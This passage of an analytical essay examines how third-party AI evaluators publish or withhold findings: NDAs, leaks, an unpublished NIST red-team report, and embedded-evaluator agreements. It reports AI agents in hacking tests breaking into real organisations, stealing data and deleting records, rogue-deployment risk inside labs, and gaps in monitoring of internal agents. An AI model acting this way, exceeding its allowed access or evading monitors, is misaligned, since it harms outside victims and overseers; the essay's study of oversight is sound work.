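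Detailed scales can reward length in a similar way. On the scale from 0 to 3 that Reuel and colleagues used for social impacts, a card with one sentence about weaknesses in long conversations would get a 1 for the fraud test. Adding the figure of 12 in 40 would raise the score to 2. If the company instead left out the fraud test and described a reassuring test of hate speech over four pages, the card would get a 3 for hate speech, and nobody scoring it would know that anything was missing.

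Studies that score system cards can't correct for selective reporting because the total number of tests is unknown. If one company commissions three outside tests and reports all three, and another commissions nine and reports the best three, their cards may be identical. The scores also don't show whether the testers were free to publish the other six. The only evidence on that is the few public contract terms and companies' own answers to surveys.

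A count of the tests commissioned would help more than another page about any one of them. Like the advance announcements discussed earlier, the count would have to be recorded before the results are known. Testers could, for instance, enter each engagement in a register when it begins. Evaluation Cards leaves such commitments to separate registration systems, and none of the indices yet gives a company credit for using one.

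## Findings that stayed private, leaked or came out late

There is no register of tests, so outsiders usually learn about an unreported finding when a tester talks, a journalist asks or a company decides to publish. Four episodes between 2022 and 2026 came to light in these ways. They prove that findings are suppressed and delayed, but not how often, because nobody can study the cases that stayed hidden. The cases that surface probably also involve more dramatic findings than most, or testers unusually willing to anger a company.

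### GPT-4's testers

The Alignment Research Center team that later became METR tested GPT-4, and its tests appeared in OpenAI's system card. Some people took this work for an audit, and METR eventually wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. The work was "all under NDA", and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. There was no formal expectation that the results would influence release decisions. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, since it could not train GPT-4 further and never had the version OpenAI released.

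OpenAI had disclosed the limits on access in the card, so a careful reader could already discount the result. But METR had no right to publish. If it had found OpenAI's summary too reassuring, it could not have told anyone, and readers would have taken its silence for agreement. METR did not complain about the summary in its clarification, so this weakness in the arrangement is not evidence that OpenAI hid anything.

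For a while METR had little to keep confidential. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked companies' safety practices, wrote in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since its work on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. The blog listed leaks, including leaked demonstrations of models misbehaving, among the possible downsides of giving evaluators early access.

The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen GPT-4 testers in April 2023, a month after the model's launch. They included academics, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model, most of them for about $100 an hour. OpenAI had used their findings to retrain GPT-4 before releasing it widely. The testers' terms may have allowed the interviews, OpenAI may have consented to them, or the testers may have risked breaching confidentiality.

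Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022 but didn't tell his story publicly until the following year. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that later ran the story on its own podcast, he rushed it out on 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. In his essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz says he doesn't think he did.

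The model Labenz first tested would help with anything, from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI later gave him a "safety edition", which he found almost as compliant. The outline of his story in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* describes what happened next. He asked OpenAI how it planned to control later models and got no details. He discussed his worries with AI experts, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board before doing anything more public. He reached a board member who had not tried GPT-4 and urged them to look into the gap between what the model could do and how well OpenAI could control it. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme over his conversations.

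This is Labenz's version, and OpenAI might tell it differently. Any company would be alarmed to learn that a tester was discussing an unreleased model with outsiders, whatever his reasons. OpenAI had also retrained the model before the launch, and Labenz credits the company with taking safety more seriously after GPT-4.

Nathan Labenz's most important finding from red teaming GPT-4 was that a member of the board that was supposed to oversee OpenAI had not used the company's most powerful model. Publishing this would not have helped attackers or competitors, but a confidentiality clause as broad as the one in OpenAI's later supplier terms, which covers information about its business, would still make it confidential. The public learned of it eight months after GPT-4's launch, and might never have learned of it without the crisis over Sam Altman's firing.

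A company could avoid a repeat by naming a director whom testers may contact directly. Directors are already entitled to the company's secrets, so nothing would leak. The arrangement would work even where whistleblower law doesn't protect contractors, unless the director ignored a tester's warning.

### The Sora leak

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, shared their access through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, along with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). For a few hours, anyone could type a description and get a ten-second video.

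The artists who leaked Sora called themselves "Sora PR Puppets". TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* quotes their complaint that OpenAI had promised them roles as "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners" but was using them for "art washing". They objected to working unpaid and to pressure to discuss only Sora's good points. Hill's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Following Sora Video Generator Leak* reports that they also accused OpenAI of controlling what early testers did with their videos.

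The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusations and described the programme as voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. OpenAI said that hundreds of artists had helped it set priorities for new features and safeguards, and that it required them only to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private. The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because a tester who can leave a programme at any time may still be restricted in what she can say about it while she takes part.

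The Sora leak revealed the product and the leakers' complaints, but no safety findings. OpenAI apparently then cut off access for all early users, including those who had no part in the leak. Any who were testing Sora's safeguards at the time would have had to stop.

The letter and the leak are separate issues. OpenAI had good reason to stop strangers from using an unfinished video generator, but much less reason to stop artists from criticising their working conditions or showing a disappointing video next to an impressive one. If OpenAI had clearly permitted such criticism and comparisons, it would have resolved one of the group's complaints, though not the one about pay.

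### A government report that never appeared

In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, lists the targets as Meta's Llama model, the modelling platform Anote, a generator of video avatars from Synthesia, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Company representatives attended.

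The researchers found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in certain languages other than English. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own framework for AI risks, and some of the framework's categories proved too vague to be useful.

The participants wrote a report that NIST never published. One of them confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short post on a Williams College website, and noted that the report had been due out in January 2025, the month President Trump took office. The public learned of the findings from WIRED in August 2025, ten months after the exercise.

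There is first-hand evidence that NIST never published the report, but the evidence about why is all anonymous. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, which suggests that the change of president was not the only reason. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

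Nothing in these accounts suggests that a company blocked the report. A public body can suppress findings without an NDA by not publishing them. Better contracts between testers and developers would not have helped here, but it did help that the participants felt able to talk to a journalist, some of them anonymously.

A news story is a poor replacement for the report. The 139 methods covered four quite different products, and readers can't tell from the total which product was weakest or how serious each failure was. Developers and users who were not at the conference also did not get the details. The missing details mattered most for Llama, because anyone who had already downloaded the model needed to protect their own copy. In July 2025, while the report was still unpublished, the Trump administration released an action plan calling for the same kind of testing.

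### One vendor, four developers

The most recent case arose from a mistake in tests by Irregular, which runs hacking exercises on unreleased models for several of the largest developers and later assessed GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* puts Irregular's staff at roughly 45. In a typical exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they had it by mistake, and several broke into real organisations during 2026.

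| Developer | When its models reached real systems | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One incident in January; three more from April | Its own searches, on 24 July for three and in August for the fourth | 30 July for three; after 31 August for the fourth |
| OpenAI | No firm date | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | No firm date | Irregular told it | 5 August |
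| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its tests and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. In one, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact the victims the same day. It could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

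OpenAI moved about as quickly. Its post (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the fictional target's name matched a real web address, and that the company's model mistook the real site for part of the exercise and broke into it. Meta confirmed its incident a day later and attributed the error to Irregular (Cybersecurity Docket, *Meta*). Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts.

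For about seven weeks, Google did not publicly disclose that its Gemini model had guessed a password to get into one company, then used login details it found online to enter two others. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed this only after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. By then, Google was "one of the only AI labs" that had not disclosed such a lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

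Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's view that the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had stopped after identifying the companies as real and nobody had suffered damage. Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, which was the most urgent thing to do. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, but the comparison is weak because a company that runs a bounty invites people to look for flaws, and these three had issued no such invitation. The absence of damage is also a matter of luck once a model has got into the network.

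Anthropic's faster disclosure also had a drawback. The company's first search missed the January incident because it relied on an AI system and covered only the tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found the incident only while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, from many kinds of work besides hacking tests, and found no further cases of similar severity.

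Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it mainly blamed the test setup, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it said their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also reported that one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, whereas in July it had mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. Readers who saw only the July post would have thought the incidents milder than they were. But waiting for the full analysis would have left the public uninformed for longer, and Anthropic had labelled the post as its current understanding. Publishing early and correcting later seems the better policy, provided the correction gets as much attention as the original.

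### Whether client confidentiality hid the shared fault

Irregular worked for all four developers, so it was the only party that could easily compare what had happened to each. Its duties to its clients may have kept anyone from seeing that all four had the same problem.

Before late July, confidentiality probably made little difference. Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until its review. Irregular estimates in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's rate was six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a client with 5,000 runs would have about an 80% chance of seeing no break-in. Pooling several clients' records would have improved the odds of noticing, and confidentiality makes pooling harder. But there is no sign that anyone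 saw a warning and kept it from the others. Most likely, the incidents went unnoticed because nobody was reading the logs closely enough.

Confidentiality did little to slow private warnings. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and warned Google before the end of the month. OpenAI wrote in its post that Irregular had informed it of related incidents at other companies.

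On 7 August, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients had had the problem. The company replied that the investigation was ongoing and that it could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already told Google by then, but the public had to wait longer.

A week later, Irregular published its findings, saying it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes. Google did not comment until five weeks after that. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular wrote more cautiously of letting "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures. Most readers would still have concluded that the list of three was complete.

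Irregular announced that it had waited for its clients. Whether a contract required it to wait can only be inferred. Its phrase about respect suggests courtesy, or a wish to keep customers, but a company under an NDA might well have chosen the same words. Irregular could have published the number of affected clients without naming them, though there are so few large developers that reporters would soon have identified the fourth.

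Irregular's account of a single shared fault only partly fits the incidents. The company traces the disclosures to one evaluation scenario, with a fictional name that turned out to be real. This fits OpenAI's incident, one of Anthropic's and the first of Google's, but it fits the others less well, since Anthropic described a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The internet connection was common to all of them. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of making several compromises sound like one. His criticism has some merit, because there were many victims even if there was only one mistake, and Irregular's post gives no total. The developers had a bias of their own, since a fault at a supplier reflects better on them than a model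 that attacks strangers.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the incidents shared a cause, one badly configured test, they show a problem with managing a supplier rather than what four developers' models can do. The article dates all the incidents to May, which doesn't match Anthropic's account, but the distinction is useful. By early August the public knew enough to draw it for three of the developers, but it didn't learn until September that a fourth, Google, had the same problem. Google therefore avoided several weeks of questions while its rivals answered them.

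Another tester, UK AISI, published sooner. On 28 July it discovered that models in one of its own hacking tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, had taken unauthorised actions outside the test. It told OpenAI on 3 August and had published its own account by the next day. OpenAI's post attributes most of the incidents to models from "another lab", but Martin reports that UK AISI named Anthropic's Mythos 5. UK AISI may have found it easier to name a developer because, as a government institute, it doesn't depend on developers for its income.

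### A duty to tell past clients

The Irregular case has prompted a proposal to change testing contracts. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, points out that most such contracts require a vendor to tell a client only about problems in that client's own tests. Under the proposed clause, a vendor that finds a serious defect in its test environment would have to notify every client whose tests had used that environment, even if it found the defect during another client's test. The notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that had failed, and whether the model had contacted outside systems.

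Clients could also ask the vendor to check their past runs for the faulty configuration. To do this, the vendor would need a dated record of each run, including the environment version, the model's actual network access, its targets and its safeguards. The vendor could then answer each client without revealing anything about the others.

Anthropic missed its January incident at first because it didn't realise that the tests involved had internet access. An accurate record of each run's network access would have put those tests on the list from the start. The record must come from measurement, because Irregular believed the model was offline and would have recorded that for every run.

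The duty to notify would have changed less, because Irregular warned its large clients within days anyway. A smaller client might not get the same warning unless a contract required it. That client would want to know even if its model had attacked nobody, because unexpected internet access could also have affected its test scores. If it had already published those scores in a system card, it might have to correct them.

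Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require data destruction, but a vendor that had destroyed everything could not check old runs. Deleting the transcripts and keeping a short technical record would allow for both destruction and later checks. The vendor could then identify the exposed runs, but could not always tell what the models had done in them.

OpenAI promised clearer rules for how the parties notify each other of incidents, and Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them.

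A duty to inform clients would still not require anyone to inform the public. Google knew about its incidents in July and chose not to publish them, which the proposed clause would have allowed. A vendor could instead reserve the right to describe a serious defect publicly after a fixed period, without naming clients. That would give developers time to warn victims, and no single client could delay publication by staying silent.

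US agencies have since addressed public disclosure, but only in voluntary guidance. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the request to notify the government extends to near misses, so it applies even when no harm has occurred. The agencies ask organisations to inform the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible, so Google could have followed the guidance and still decided that public disclosure was not appropriate in its case.

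## Evaluations run under different publication terms

Evaluators and developers can avoid some disputes over disclosure by agreeing before the work begins on what the evaluator may publish. Since October 2025, METR has worked with AI companies under several sets of terms, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made new agreements with METR and other evaluators. The engagements also differed in subject, length and access, so the terms explain only part of the difference in what the public learned.

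### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In one arrangement, the developer writes the report and the evaluator publishes a review of it. METR lists five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, on 28 October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage, meaning a model working against the people who rely on it. The second, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The other three each covered one section of a broader report: the sections on automated research in the February and August 2026 reports, and the August section on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

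METR had access to the unredacted text, so it could tell readers whether the argument depends on the redacted passages. Nobody outside the company could do this for most of the system cards discussed earlier. Readers also get a second opinion on the same evidence from a named author.

A review is limited to evidence the company has already chosen. If Anthropic left the invented fraud test out of a risk report, a reviewer could object that the report didn't cover long conversations, but she might have no way of knowing that someone had run 40 of them and the model had helped in 12.

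Reviews also come late. METR published its opinion of the February section on 8 May, and its opinions of the two August sections on 20 October and 5 November. If Anthropic released each report in the month named in its title, readers had only the company's version for at least seven weeks. The delay is less harmful for a report on a company's general practices than for one on a new model, though practices can also change in seven weeks.

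### One public report on four companies

METR wanted to write the main report itself. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to regularly assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results in public reports on the industry. The first attempt, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came out in May and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

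Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the evidence included misbehaviour that companies had reported to it privately. An evaluator without an agreement could not have used those incidents.

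METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, although its conclusion was uncomfortable for all of them. A month later, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had not made the project's better terms its general practice.

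Any of the companies could also leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. Because METR wrote the private reports before that stage, a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then left. There is no evidence that a fifth company joined, received an alarming private report and withdrew, but the agreement would have hidden it if one had.

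Four competitors may have agreed to take part in an untested process only because they could leave silently. A better version would let companies withdraw without explanation only until testing starts. After that, METR could announce that a company had left, so readers would know some findings were missing without learning what they were.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says in its redaction statement that, apart from the cases noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

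The statement helps readers judge whether METR's conclusions hold, but it is less useful for other questions, such as which company monitors its agents worst. METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, and a detail that would have answered that question could have been removed without any note of the omission. The public therefore learned a good deal about the industry but little that would help a customer choose between the four companies.

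METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask for approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response. That seems a sensible amount of review, since a company can point out a mistake within a week but can't delay the report by not answering.

METR's relationships with the companies still affected the text. METR writes that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. A reader commented under the post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator that wants to work with a company again may start to judge unflattering claims more harshly and leave out more of them.

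### Two engagements at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did two pieces of work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In one, they investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved while breaking into Hugging Face in July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers took part, two of them from METR. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

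Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also played a minor part in the incident. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

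OpenAI had broad rights to redact the public report, which appeared in August. Even so, the report contained far more than a company summary normally would, including passages from the agents' reasoning and an account of what the investigators had been unable to do. Critics objected that the agreed scope covered only 7 to 13 July and a fixed list of questions, although the agents' activity had begun earlier and continued later. They could do so because the investigators had published the limits of their work, which shows that an evaluator's right to describe its restrictions is valuable even when those restrictions are severe.

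The other engagement tested how well OpenAI monitored the agents it used internally. It followed a pilot at Anthropic in March, in which one METR employee spent three weeks on part of that company's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI staff accompanied them and the devices they worked on never left the building.

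METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, as the evaluators had agreed. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

There was a good case for keeping much of the 61 pages private, because publishing instructions for evading a company's monitoring would be dangerous. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend. A note that OpenAI had removed a passage about, say, how quickly it responds to alerts wouldn't help an attacker. Without such a note, readers can't tell whether a subject is missing because the evaluators didn't study it, because they had agreed to keep the summary broad, or because OpenAI took it out.

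CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports a useful estimate from the summary that the system could monitor only 75% to 94% of what OpenAI's internal agents did, counting agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The researchers' estimate describes the system on or before 21 July and was three months old when the public saw it. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review.

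OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked. OpenAI may have spent the ten weeks between the end of the work and the summary on repairs, which would fit the practice of coordinated disclosure. An assurance that faults have been fixed is more credible if the people who found them can test the fixes, but METR and Redwood had no published arrangement to do so.

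### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. He argued that such evaluators were key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues record that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled general support, and that the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' association, endorsed the idea with its own minimum conditions.

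The pledges left publication terms to be negotiated. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried the findings could reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the labs' earlier dealings said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. When it is, the two sides argue over redactions.

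Companies also fear that evaluators who work in their offices could take what they learn to rivals. The fear is understandable, since METR, for example, now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Control over publication does little to prevent this, because an evaluator who moves to a competitor still remembers what the company removed from her report. Supervised devices, separate teams for competing clients and waiting periods before a new job address the problem more directly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Once a company has those protections, the fear of rivals justifies removing particular secrets from a report, but not deciding whether the report is published.

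### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with alignment colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

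METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among these categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

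The grounds for withholding information about customers and legal advice should rarely get in the way of a safety finding. The ground covering model architecture is more likely to, because evaluators and companies rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, and how much a model can work out without writing it down depends partly on its architecture. Anthropic's agreement also bars METR from seeing architecture information, so METR may not always know what it would have wanted to publish, and its right to object in public helps only with material it has seen.

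METR is in the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR has similar publication rights to the middle tier but much wider access.

SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR reviewed two sections of the same report. Biological details can be dangerous, so Anthropic has good reason to read SecureBio's text before publication. A right to remove dangerous details would meet that need, whereas a right of approval also covers SecureBio's opinion of the company. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after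 the review, which could make SecureBio uncomfortable about criticising the company.

According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it, although the company still chooses them.

### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

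OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each assessor got different terms, although Altman had seemed to promise a single kind of access.

Apollo Research's publication terms are the most detailed. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions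 affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

In the invented fraud case, an engineer might tell an evaluator over lunch that her team had known about the weakness that appeared in long conversations before the previous release. The evaluator could look for a dated test record and publish what it showed. Without access to such records, the evaluator could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, the evaluator could report that the company had declined to confirm information about when it learned of the weakness. Readers would then know roughly what was missing, which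 is much better than an unexplained gap. The rule also protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes.

The arrangement works only if engineers talk to the evaluator, Apollo. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may speak to. If someone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about her manager's handling of a test might well decide to say nothing. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

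METR's first assessment is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

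Transluce will spend about six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's earlier contracts had a similar rule on unreleased models. The restriction matters more now because a company may use a powerful model internally for months without ever selling it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with wider access early in 2027.

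Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Thezvi compares this to contract work and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but it is not outside scrutiny in the same sense as Apollo's reports.

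By the end of November, Anthropic had given METR the access it promised. OpenAI had signed its agreements, but The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that Apollo's start date was still unknown. The terms of five engagements compare as follows.

| Term | Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Monitoring review, OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
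|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, private information | Incident records, but not the main model | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and approved staff |
| Duration | One month | Six days on site | Three weeks | Ongoing | Four months |
| Company's right to approve the text | None | Unclear | Unclear | None | Unclear |
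| Company's right to redact | Any non-public information about itself | Broad | Sensitive information | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Evaluator's right to disclose redactions | Yes | Unclear | Not independently | Yes, and to dispute them | Yes, with their effect on conclusions |
| Company's right to exit | Silently, until it approved disclosures | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
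| Reports | One private report per company, one public report | Public report | 61 pages in private, a broad public summary | METR's own public assessments | Two public reports planned |

### Whether these evaluations are independent

Mother Jones argues that OpenAI's new assessments are not independent. In many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its staff they can meet. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI also set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's objections are based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

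Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees point out what evaluators have overlooked. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may make remaining employees more cautious with evaluators.

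OpenAI told the broadcaster that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also links the programme to the White House accord it signed in September. The programme may satisfy that accord, but it doesn't satisfy Altman's promise, because employees aren't usually limited to speaking with approved colleagues.

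METR has largely accepted the criticism of its work. It wrote that the Frontier Risk Report "was not designed to provide robust accountability", citing the silent exit, the redactions and the effect of its relationships with companies. It stands by the conclusions and regards the project as an excellent step towards a form of assessment that others could repeat. It also wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

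The critics and METR disagree more about whether a limited evaluation is worth having than about the facts. A company could take credit for outside scrutiny while controlling what the outsiders see. But without the monitoring review, the public would not know that OpenAI's system had missed part of its internal traffic or that outsiders had found new vulnerabilities. Those findings are believable despite OpenAI's redaction rights, because the company had no obvious reason to let evaluators exaggerate them. A reassuring result needs more support. If Apollo reports that it found no attempts at subversion, readers will need to know which models, records and people OpenAI kept from it. Apollo's right to describe those limits may be the most important term in its agreement.

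### What embedded evaluators should be able to publish

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The report should give the scope, findings, evidence, main uncertainties and any advice the developer has not yet followed. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions were material to the conclusions.

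Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to this on redaction and editorial control, but the reported terms include no publication schedule. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly pace, but the engagement then ends. A schedule also needs a limit on how long review can take. The monitoring review at OpenAI became public ten weeks after the work finished. With the same delay, a quarterly report would appear about three weeks before the next one was due to be written.

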